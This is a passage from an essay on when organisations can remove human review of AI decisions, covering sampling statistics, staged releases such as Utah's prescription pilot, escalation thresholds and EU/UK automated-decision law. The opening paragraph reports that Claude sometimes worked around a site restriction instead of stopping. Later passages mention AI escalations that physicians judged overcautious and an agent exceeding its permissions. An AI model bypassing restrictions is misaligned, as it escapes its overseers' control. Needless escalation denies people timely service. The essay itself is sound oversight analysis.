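Evidence from refunds can't replace evidence from payments. An agent that reads courier records well may still miss a forged invoice, and fraudsters put more effort into stealing €8,000 than €30. If the managers drew 3,000 cases at random from refunds and payments together, only about 30 would be payments. Even if all 30 were correct, the error rate for payments could be as high as 10%. An agent that behaves well in ordinary cases may also behave differently when a task is blocked. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed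 Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

The marketplace handles 3,000 refunds in under four hours, but one morning without errors is much weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Mistakes with a shared cause occur together, so the cases aren't independent. To rule out a fault that makes every refund wrong on one day in 50, the company has to count days instead of refunds, and it needs about 150 days without errors.

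Managers can also mislead themselves by restarting the count after every mistake and dropping review as soon as they reach 3,000 correct refunds in a row. An AI that gets one refund in 500 wrong, twice the permitted rate, would pass this test after about ten days on average. The company should choose the sample before it looks at any results, and count every mistake in it.

### From parallel running to partial release

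Companies usually begin with parallel running, also called shadow mode. The AI decides every case, but its decisions have no effect, and clerks decide the same cases without seeing its answers. Where the two decisions differ, a senior employee works out which was right. At the marketplace this costs little at first, because the clerks already decide these cases.

The senior employee should also examine some cases in which the clerk and the AI agree, since both can be wrong. A second AI is a poor substitute for this check. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups that differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups chose the same topic, but human coders had chosen a different one. In a separate test, Yorke ran one set-up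 five times unchanged, and 5.4% of the questions received a different topic at least once. An AI that decides a case correctly in a parallel run may therefore decide the same case differently next month.

Dropping the awkward cases from a trial makes the AI look better than it is. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed. A marketplace that left disputed claims out of its count would overstate its AI's accuracy in the same way.

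Parallel running can't show how people respond to the AI. Once buyers learn that sending a photograph gets them a refund within seconds, some may send fake photographs. The next step is therefore a partial release, in which the AI acts alone on a random 5% of refunds, or 1,000 a day. Its spending caps limit the damage, and the refunds that clerks still handle provide a comparison from the same days.

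### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying a staged release in medicine. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases. In the first, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, physicians check only a random sample. The AI may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician.

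Published accounts differ on how much evidence is needed to end the first phase. Fortune (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, whereas *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, says they review the first 250 patients. Even if physicians found no errors in 250 renewals in a category, the error rate there could still be as high as 1.2%. The pilot covers 192 drugs, so 250 patients in all would average little more than one per drug.

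According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of early cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. A disagreement isn't always an error by the AI, and according to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This is a reasonable comparison with current practice, but it can't establish a very low error rate, because physicians who often disagree can't all be right.

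The severity of the disagreements is more informative. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the review data and that the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review. A company that tests its own AI has the same conflict of interest and can also reduce it through independent review.

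In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused because a physician still approved every renewal, but that is true only of the first phase. Later phases will need evidence that the AI is safe without that approval, and physicians who know their approval is required may produce somewhat different data from those who check a sample afterwards.

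### Sampled audit after release

After review ends, the company still needs to know whether the AI's error rate is rising. A fixed percentage is a poor way to set the size of the audit sample. At ten per cent, auditors would check 2,000 refunds a day but only 20 supplier payments, and would need 150 days to check 3,000 supplier payments.

Managers can instead choose the sample size based on the error rate they want to detect. If 2% of refunds go wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. At €4 each, auditing 150 refunds a day costs €600, compared with €80,000 for reviewing them all. Auditors may add suspicious-looking cases, but they should count these separately, because including them in the sample would exaggerate the error rate.

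An audit measures the error rate but finds mistakes only after they are made, so even a perfect audit is too late for decisions that do serious and irreversible harm when they are wrong.

### When review should come back

It is easier to agree on the conditions for restoring review before anything has gone wrong, since a manager who has just reported savings may hesitate to give them up. The marketplace might adopt these rules:

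| Event | Immediate response | When the AI acts alone again |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors find eight or more mistakes in 3,000 refunds | Clerks approve the kinds of refund affected | After a repair and a new sample that meets the original standard |
| The company changes the AI model or its instructions | The new version runs in parallel while the old one continues | When the new version meets the original standard |
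| A new courier joins | Clerks approve refunds for that courier | After enough checked cases from that courier |
| An agent exceeds its permissions | Staff stop it at the payment system | After an investigation and a manager's approval |

The threshold of eight mistakes in a sample of 3,000 refunds allows for chance. An AI with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 makes three mistakes in a sample of that size on average, and eight or more about 1% of the time. If the rate has risen to 5 in 1,000, the sample has a 98% chance of containing at least eight. A threshold of four would catch smaller increases, but it would raise a false alarm about one time in three when the rate was still 1 in 1,000.

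A change of model makes much of the old evidence irrelevant because the new model may fail on different cases, even if it is better on average. The company may not notice the change if its supplier updates the model without changing its name. Yorke ran the repeated tests about five months after the original experiment and used the supplier's general name for the model instead of a dated version, so it couldn't separate the effects of the set-ups from changes over time. The marketplace should use a fixed version where the supplier offers one.

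An organisation can restore human review for part of a decision class. Utah removed several medications, including a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list the AI could renew after safety concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The rest of the pilot continued. If one courier's records become unreliable, clerks can take over refunds involving that courier and leave the others with the AI.

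After a fault, staff should search the record from well before the first visible mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents worked together. In the median run, the original error occurred 18% of the way through, and the symptom appeared much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. An AI model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

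Restarting the agents from an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. Restarting can also do harm, because an agent may repeat a payment that the bank has already made. If the marketplace finds a wrong payment on Friday, staff should compare the agent's records with the bank's, look for other payments with the same cause, and fix that cause before the agent resumes.

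The company also needs people who can take the work back. If it has let most of its 200 refund clerks go, it can't restore full review immediately. It can have the remaining clerks review the doubtful refunds and delay the rest, provided it has told buyers how long a refund may take.

### Escalation by confidence

A company can also remove review for some cases and keep it for others, according to how sure the AI is. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out where the cut-off should be. Let *q* be the AI's probability of being right, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review. If the AI acts alone, the average loss is (1 − *q*)*L*. A reviewer who never makes a mistake costs *c*. The case should go to the reviewer when *c* is the smaller amount, which happens when

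*q* < 1 − *d*, where *d* = *c*/*L*.

If a review costs €4 and an error costs €100, *d* is 4%, so the AI should refer any case where its confidence is below 96% to a clerk. The cut-off is about 87% for a €30 refund and 99.95% for an €8,000 payment. A single threshold for the whole company would therefore send clerks too many refunds or too few payments.

The rule assumes a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer has a catch rate of *r* and never overturns a correct decision, the break-even formula gives a cut-off of 1 − *d*/*r* instead, so a poor reviewer should see fewer cases. In the €100 case, the cut-off falls to about 93% with a catch rate of 60% and to about 71% with a catch rate of 13.6%.

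Chow's rule also depends on calibration, meaning that the AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an overconfident AI reports 97% confidence in 1,000 claims worth €100 each but gets only 90% of them right. All the claims are above the 96% cut-off, so no clerk sees them. The managers expect to lose €3,000 but lose €10,000. A perfect reviewer would have prevented these losses for €4,000.

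To check calibration, the company can group past decisions by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. If decisions marked 97% were right only 90% of the time, the system should treat them as 90%. This works well for ordinary cut-offs but takes a lot of data for strict ones. To confirm that the AI is right at least 99.95% of the time, the marketplace would need about 6,000 payments in the highest group with no errors, which would take 30 days to collect even if every payment fell in that group.

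The number that a company calls confidence may not be the probability that an answer is right. In all eight set-ups, Yorke flagged an answer for human review if its score was below 0.99. The share of flagged answers ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, although accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. In the set-up that flagged 0.9%, at least 29% of the answers that were not flagged must have differed from the human coding. The score came from the probability of one fragment of the model's output, and in some set-ups the model produced that fragment before it reached its final answer.

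Even a well-calibrated AI may send people the wrong cases, because its confidence doesn't show whether a person would do better. "Learning to defer" methods therefore use past decisions to estimate the reviewer's accuracy as well as the AI's. Suppose the marketplace has two kinds of €100 claim, and a clerk who receives a claim decides it alone.

| Claim | AI is right | Clerk is right | Average cost if the AI decides | Average cost if the clerk decides |
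|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched lamp, with photograph | 90% | 95% | €10 | €9 |
| Courier record in a foreign language | 85% | 70% | €15 | €34 |

Chow's rule would send both claims to the clerk. A system that has learned to defer would send only the lamp claim, even though the AI is less sure about the courier record. But the company needs enough clerk decisions on both kinds of claim to estimate the clerks' accuracy, and the estimates become outdated when staff change or the same clerks have more cases.

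### An AI whose influence rises and falls

All these methods give each case either to the AI or to a person. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a weight *α* between 0 and 1 instead:

action = *α* × AI's recommendation + (1 − *α*) × reference recommendation.

The reference recommendation comes from a process that the organisation has validated independently, and *α* is the weight given to the AI's recommendation. The organisation ignores the AI when *α* is zero and follows it completely when *α* is one. If the AI recommends keeping 60% of a fund in shares, the reference is 40% and *α* is 0.25, the fund keeps 45% in shares.

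The weight changes as evidence arrives. In the model, the environment is in one of several hidden states, such as a calm market or a stressed one, and the probability of each is updated by Bayes' rule. Suppose earlier evidence gives an 80% chance of calm and a 20% chance of stress, and the AI's reading of today's news gives 30% to calm and 70% to stress. Multiplying the two probabilities for each state gives 0.24 for calm and 0.14 for stress, so the new chance of calm is 0.24/0.38, or 63%.

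Dixon then calculates a "Belief-at-Risk" of *H*(1 + *D*)*C*, where *H* measures how uncertain the organisation is about the state, *D* measures how sharply its belief has just changed and *C* is the expected loss. If stress causes a loss of 10 units and calm causes none, the move from 80% to 63% raises this figure from 1.4 to 3.8. A higher figure increases the penalty on a large weight. The model selects the weight with the best expected long-run result after subtracting this penalty and others for ordinary risk, for departing from the reference and for the work of intervening.

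The AI's stated confidence has no direct effect on the weight. In a replay of historical market data, Dixon varied only the stated confidence, and the weight stayed at 0.761. When Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence and held the stated confidence fixed, the weight rose from 0.262 to 0.761.

Dixon compared the model with five simpler policies. Static delegation keeps the weight fixed. A confidence threshold depends on the AI's stated confidence, while reliability-only delegation depends on its past record. Bayesian shrinkage moves quickly towards the reference when the evidence is poor. The last policy imitates SR 11-7, US guidance for banks on managing the risks of their models. All six had the same information, and each score is an average over 100 simulated markets.

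| Quality of the AI | Best policy | Score | Runner-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | Bayesian shrinkage | −0.0016 | Dixon's model | −0.0022 |
| Unstable | Dixon's model | 0.0482 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0389 |
| Improving | Dixon's model | 0.0557 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0077 |
| High | Dixon's model | 0.0472 | SR 11-7 style | −0.0042 |

When the AI was always poor, the simpler rule won narrowly because adjusting the weight over time brought no benefit. The model's wins elsewhere are less impressive than they look because the score rewards useful AI advice and penalises risky delegation, which is close to what the model is built to maximise, while the simpler policies follow other rules. On investment performance alone, the model's average rank was 3.00 out of six, the same as the confidence threshold's.

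The replay also shows that caution can worsen results. When the AI was highly reliable, following it alone gave a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 1.556, compared with 0.393 under Dixon's model. When the AI was unreliable, the model did better, at 0.993 against 0.832. All the tests used simulated markets or past market data with deliberately altered AI outputs, so they don't show how well this approach would work for an organisation's real decisions.

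The marketplace could use a weight to combine two recommendations for tomorrow's cash reserve, because an amount between them makes sense. A seller is either suspended or not, so for decisions like that managers could instead raise or lower the share of cases that the AI decides alone, though this isn't the policy Dixon tested. The model also works only if the reference process keeps running. If the marketplace no longer makes independent decisions about refunds, its sampled audit has to provide the comparison.

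### What users do as they gain experience

Many people reduce their own oversight without a formal test. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the period from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

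Anthropic suggests that as users gain experience, they move from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correction. Data from the company's own staff fit this account. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, an AI model judged which tasks had succeeded.

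The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, but once they switch to automatic approval they can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if they paid no more attention than before. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder, a technology news site, concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

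Anthropic lists other explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may only have been changing a setting they disliked. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Software is also unusually easy to test before release, so the same habits could be riskier in work where errors are harder to see. Users who distrusted the agent may also have left before their 750th session.

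These data could reflect either learning or complacency, because the study didn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes users caught. A company could check which it is by planting errors and comparing how many its new and experienced staff catch. Switching off approval may also reduce protection only slightly if people approve as carelessly as the 1,053 testers did.

One person's experience is a poor basis for an organisation's rule, even when that person has learned well from it. Someone who has seen no disaster in 750 independent sessions, and would have noticed any that occurred, can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1 in 250. A rate of 1 in 250 may be acceptable to one person working on a hobby project, but in a company whose staff run 1,000 sessions a day it would mean about four disasters a day.

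## Decisions that affect people's well-being

Suppose the marketplace's AI mistakes genuine handbags for counterfeits and suspends an honest seller for 14 days. If the seller earns €90 a day, they lose €1,260, almost half a month's income. The marketplace loses only €28 if it normally takes €20 a day in commission from this seller and nine in ten buyers buy from another seller on the site instead.

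A limit based on the company's own losses doesn't send this decision to a person for review. If the AI may act alone whenever the company stands to lose less than €333, it can suspend the seller without asking anyone. A limit low enough to catch a loss of €28 would also send a large share of the refunds to clerks. The managers' calculations of expected shortfall also leave out the seller's loss, because it never appears in the company's accounts.

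Even €1,260 is an incomplete measure of the harm. A large retailer that also sells elsewhere would hardly notice the loss, but a seller without savings might miss a rent payment and be evicted, which compensation two months later wouldn't reverse.

### Which decisions count as significant

The ICO's draft guidance on data protection law defines a significant decision as one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A legal effect changes a person's legal status or rights, for example when an authority refuses a visa, sets a tax bill or issues a fine. A similarly significant effect has an equivalent impact on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. Under the draft guidance, organisations that are unsure whether a decision is significant should consider nine kinds of interest.

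| Interest | Examples from the regulator | Possible case at the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Financial circumstances | Credit, bank accounts, insurance | Holding back a seller's earnings |
| Employment | Recruitment, promotion | Suspending a seller who lives off the site |
| Health | Access to medical treatment | Refusing a refund for a faulty medical device |
| Education, housing, and essential services (three interests) | Grades, personalised learning | Unlikely |
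| Reputation | Scores that affect trust ratings | Lowering a seller's rating |
| Behaviour | Nudging teenagers towards unhealthy food | Targeting compulsive shoppers |
| Choices | Dynamic pricing, discriminatory offers | Showing one buyer a higher price |

Two of the regulator's examples are decisions made without human involvement. In one, an automated system freezes someone's bank account over suspected fraud. This can be a significant decision, because the person may be unable to use their money and may then miss payments. In the other, a video service recommends a film based on what a customer has watched before, which usually has too little effect to count as significant.

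Recommendations can be harmful, however. The regulator also describes an online game that profiles children as they play and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing. It considers this likely to be significant, because the system manipulates the children's behaviour.

The same decision can affect people very differently. A two-week suspension might barely matter to a seller clearing out an attic but seriously affect one who relies on the income. The regulator advises organisations to apply the legal safeguards to every decision of a given kind unless they can reliably tell which people it will seriously affect. The marketplace can't, because it doesn't know its sellers' household incomes, so it should treat all 40 daily suspensions as significant.

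Taken literally, the same advice could cover all 20,000 refund claims, since a few refusals will affect buyers who badly need the money. The cost would depend on what the law requires for decisions that count as significant, which now differs between the EU and the UK.

### Prohibition with exceptions in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions that are solely automated. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

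In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA for information about it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA claimed not to have decided anything.

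The ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. It has consequences well beyond credit. If the marketplace bought fraud scores from another company and its clerks suspended every seller with a high score, the scoring company could be making automated decisions too. It is still debatable how strongly a clerk must rely on a score for this to be the case.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would let organisations treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even when a person could make the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the rewrite would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and warned that automated decisions could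 become the default in employment and credit.

The member states have dropped the first change from their version but kept part of the second. Their draft negotiating position of June 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. The point about contracts remains in recital 38, one of the explanatory passages that accompany an EU law. Recitals can influence how courts and regulators read a law but are not binding in the same way as its articles (Barczentewicz, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed the retreat when the first compromise appeared in February, though that draft already contained the recital.

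At the marketplace, two clerks can comfortably decide 40 suspensions a day, so it is hard to argue now that the contract with sellers makes automation necessary. The recital could allow the company to reply that automation isn't ruled out just because clerks could make the decisions.

None of this is law yet, and the existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a new text. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed on their position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. Negotiations start after that. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the main changes the member states want to make to the GDPR, none of them to Article 22, so the June wording has probably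 survived.

### Permission with safeguards in the UK

On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. An organisation may now automate significant decisions without showing that one of the three EU exceptions applies, although it still needs a lawful basis for using the personal data. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

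Two restrictions remain. The ICO explains that decisions based even partly on special category data, such as information about health or religion, need the person's explicit consent unless the organisation can show that the decision is necessary for a contract or that a law requires or authorises it. An organisation relying on either of these alternatives must also meet a condition of substantial public interest. Organisations also cannot automate a significant decision if their lawful basis is a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose the law approves in advance.

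In practice, the EU and UK rules differ in when a person looks at the case. In the EU, the marketplace would normally need a clerk to decide a suspension before it took effect. In the UK, the AI could suspend the seller at once, and a clerk would examine the case if the seller objected. If the answer took three days, an honest seller would lose €270, compared with €1,260. But review on request helps only people who know they can ask for it. PPC Land, a trade news site, cites research by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

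The British approach makes it practical to define "significant" broadly. The marketplace could let every buyer who is refused a refund easily reach a clerk. If the EU's rule covered all of those refusals, a clerk would have to decide each case before the marketplace refused the refund, unless an exception applied.

### Rules for particular kinds of decision

The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter than Article 22. It covers drivers, couriers and others who work through digital platforms, including the self-employed. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their account, and the platform can't avoid this through a contract or the worker's consent. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive generally binds companies only through those national laws, so workers in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait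 for this protection.

The directive probably doesn't protect the marketplace's sellers, because the marketplace doesn't organise their work, but other EU rules help them after a suspension. Under the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest online platforms must have an internal complaints system and may not decide complaints solely by automated means. This also protects sellers that trade as companies, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR protects only people. An older regulation on platforms and their business users also has rules on suspensions. The EU plans to repeal most of that regulation, but the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) would keep the suspension rules for now.

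The AI Act instead lists uses of AI that count as high-risk. The list includes systems for hiring and managing workers, assessing students, checking people's creditworthiness, pricing their health insurance and deciding whether they receive public benefits. It also covers certain systems in policing, migration, the courts, critical infrastructure and biometrics. Being on the list doesn't prevent an AI from deciding alone, but it brings duties to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. According to Barczentewicz, the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the EU adopted this part of the omnibus on 29 June 2026.

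Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's AI may approve care but may not refuse, delay or alter it on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do that. California's privacy regulator has also adopted rules for automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. From 1 January 2027, businesses that already automate such decisions must notify people in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

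| Rule | May AI make the decision alone? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | In force; the EU is negotiating changes |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Yes, with safeguards | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive | Not if it restricts, suspends or ends a worker's account | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
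| AI Act, high-risk list | Yes, if the system meets the Act's requirements | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| California, health insurance | It may approve care but not refuse it as medically unnecessary | In force since January 2025 |
| California, privacy rules | Yes, with notice and usually a right to opt out | Existing uses must comply from 1 January 2027 |

### Uber's automated deactivations

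The largest penalty so far for automated decisions concerns a case much like the marketplace's suspensions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and passenger ratings, and temporarily blocked accounts it flagged for suspected fraud. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters) reports that the suspected frauds included taking detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Drivers with low ratings could also lose their accounts, in some cases permanently.

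In France, 171 Uber drivers reported their experiences to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, in 2020. The Dutch data protection authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU.

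On 21 August 2026, the authority announced the third fine from this complaint, €824,990,000. It found that no human had taken part in the deactivations and that they significantly affected the drivers, who couldn't earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. It also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said the decisions should have been "looked at first by a human being", according to PPC Land.

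Uber rejects the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. It told Just Auto that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". According to Sterling, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it didn't make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It added that few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

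The dispute over permanent deactivations depends on what Uber's staff did, which a court may now have to establish. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found, in a case brought by other drivers, that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. Even if Uber wins this point, it could still have broken the law, because the authority also objected to temporary suspensions. Saying that these were brief is a weak defence, because Uber's drivers depend on each week's fares.

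The 126 drivers are also a poor measure of the harm, because that number covers one year and leaves out everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The authority hasn't published a total. The fine works out to about €6.5 million for each of the 126, but the authority based it on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. By PPC Land's calculation, the fine is 1.85% of that turnover, or 46% of the legal maximum.

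Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land, and the final amount may be much lower. The article cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled or companies were contesting close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

The authority's finding doesn't depend on how many of the drivers had committed fraud. The system would have broken Article 22 even if it had never accused an honest driver. It might have complied if a person had genuinely reviewed its decisions, even carelessly. Whether the law should work this way is both a moral and a legal question.

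### The argument for a human decider

Four demands lie behind the view that a person should make serious decisions about people. The full argument can be written like this:

1. A decision that may cost people their livelihood should treat them as individuals and not only as members of a statistical group.
2. They should be able to put their side to the decider before they lose anything.
3. The decider should be able to show mercy when a rule gives a harsh result in an unusual case.
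4. Someone should answer for the decision.
5. Only a human decider can meet all these demands.
6. Therefore a human should decide.

Most people would accept the four demands, so the argument depends mainly on whether only a human decider can meet them.

The demand for individual treatment is based on an idea of dignity. A clerk with four minutes and a risk score may also treat a seller as a statistic, while an AI can read every message the seller has sent. In that sense, dignity depends more on how the decision is made than on who makes it. Some people go further and hold that letting software take away someone's income is disrespectful, however carefully it does so, because it doesn't know what losing an income is like. Evidence about accuracy can't refute this view. But some sellers would rather face software than a prejudiced official, so it isn't obvious that respect always requires a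 person.

Being heard matters partly because the seller may know something the decider doesn't. A seller accused of offering counterfeits might have the manufacturer's invoice, and an AI can read an invoice and change its conclusion. The drivers in the Uber case lost their accounts without warning, but software could have sent them a message and waited for a reply. The demand to be heard is therefore a clearer reason for a hearing before the decision than for a human decider. If a seller's product might catch fire, the marketplace could let the AI remove that listing at once and still hear the seller before suspending the account.

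Mercy is harder to automate. Suppose a seller ships 30 orders late because their child is in hospital. The rule requires a suspension, so an AI that suspends the seller has made no error, but a clerk might see that the rule was never meant for this case. Managers can instruct an AI to make exceptions for illness, and a capable model may recognise hardships that nobody listed. Somebody still has to decide how much hardship excuses how much lateness, and the AI will repeat a poor decision across thousands of cases. Clerks, however, may show more mercy to sellers who write well or remind them of themselves.

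An organisation can be held accountable for an AI's decisions, even though nobody can dismiss or sue the AI itself. The Dutch authority, for example, fined Uber rather than a programmer. A named manager can also answer for all of an AI's suspensions, and may be better placed to do so than a clerk who approved one of them in a hurry. Green warned that such a clerk could end up with the blame.

The argument is therefore strongest for unusual cases and for losses that nobody can repair. It is a weaker reason for having a person approve every routine decision.

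### The argument for the more accurate decider

The opposing view is that requiring a human decision can harm the people it affects. A wrongful suspension costs an honest seller €1,260 whether a clerk or an AI orders it. If the AI makes fewer such mistakes, requiring a clerk means that more honest sellers lose their income. Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) concludes that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may be preferable to a right to a human one.

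There is evidence that algorithms can be more accurate than people in serious cases. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York City judges' decisions about which defendants to jail before trial. They estimated that an algorithm could have prevented up to 24.7% of crime by defendants awaiting trial while jailing the same number, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer without increasing crime. These estimates come from simulations, and a judge may reasonably care about more than the risk the algorithm predicted. The possible gains are still too large to ignore, because each unnecessary detention harms somebody.

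We can use the marketplace to test both views. Suppose the AI flags 1,000 sellers, of whom 900 have broken the rules and 100 are honest. Clerks deciding alone get 100 cases wrong, and the AI deciding alone gets 40 wrong. Under a third arrangement, the AI clears sellers by itself, but a clerk reviews each suspension it proposes. Of the sellers they review, the clerks clear 60% of the honest ones and 5% of the rule-breakers.

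| Who decides | Honest sellers suspended | Rule-breakers cleared | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks alone | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| AI alone | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| AI, with clerks reviewing suspensions | 8 | 64 | 72 |

If clerks replaced the AI, the company would suspend 30 more honest sellers, who would lose €37,800 in total, and leave 30 more rule-breakers on the site. A defender of human deciders would have to tell those sellers that being judged by a person was worth their losses, and I doubt many would agree.

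The AI alone makes the fewest mistakes in total, but the third arrangement suspends the fewest honest sellers. Compared with the AI alone, it suspends 12 fewer honest sellers but lets 44 more rule-breakers stay, so it is the better choice if one wrongful suspension is worse than about 3.7 wrongful clearances. A company that only counts mistakes assumes that the two kinds are equally bad. They rarely are, because the marketplace can flag a rule-breaker again next week but can't undo the loss of a seller's home.

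This result depends on how many of the AI's mistakes the clerks catch. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would spare about three honest sellers and still clear 44 rule-breakers. The review would then be hard to defend on grounds of well-being, although EU law might still require it.

The totals also don't show who suffers from the mistakes. If all 20 sellers whom the AI wrongly suspends deal in second-hand goods with old packaging, the same people may be suspended repeatedly. Mistakes by 50 different clerks would probably be spread more widely. The table also counts a decision as correct whenever it follows the rule, so it counts the AI's decision about the seller with a child in hospital as correct.

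### Reviewing only refusals

In the third arrangement, people review only the decisions that go against someone, as under California's health insurance law. Reviewers can then spend their limited time on the people with the most to lose, while people whose requests are approved get an answer immediately.

Letting AI make favourable decisions without human review works less well when those decisions harm somebody else. If a marketplace's AI clears a seller of dangerous chargers, buyers bear the risk, so the marketplace should also have people check a random sample of cleared sellers. If an AI gives a flat to one applicant, the next in the queue goes without. An approval can also harm the person who asked for it, as when a lender grants a loan that the borrower can't repay.

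The company also has to define what counts as a refusal. A buyer who claims €30 and receives €10 has been refused €20, and a seller whose listings move to the last page of the search results may lose as much as a suspended seller. The ICO makes a similar point with the example of a benefits system that decides whether someone is entitled to support and how much to pay, since the amount can affect whether the person can afford a home. A safe rule is to have a person review every outcome worse than what the buyer or seller asked for, including long delays. Otherwise, an AI with a target of keeping refusals low could meet it by making partial payments and requesting more documents.

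Reviewers who see only refusals can also lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. A clerk who never sees an approved claim can't notice that the AI accepted the same evidence from another buyer. Adding a few approved claims to each clerk's cases would let clerks make such comparisons.

### Putting a price on well-being

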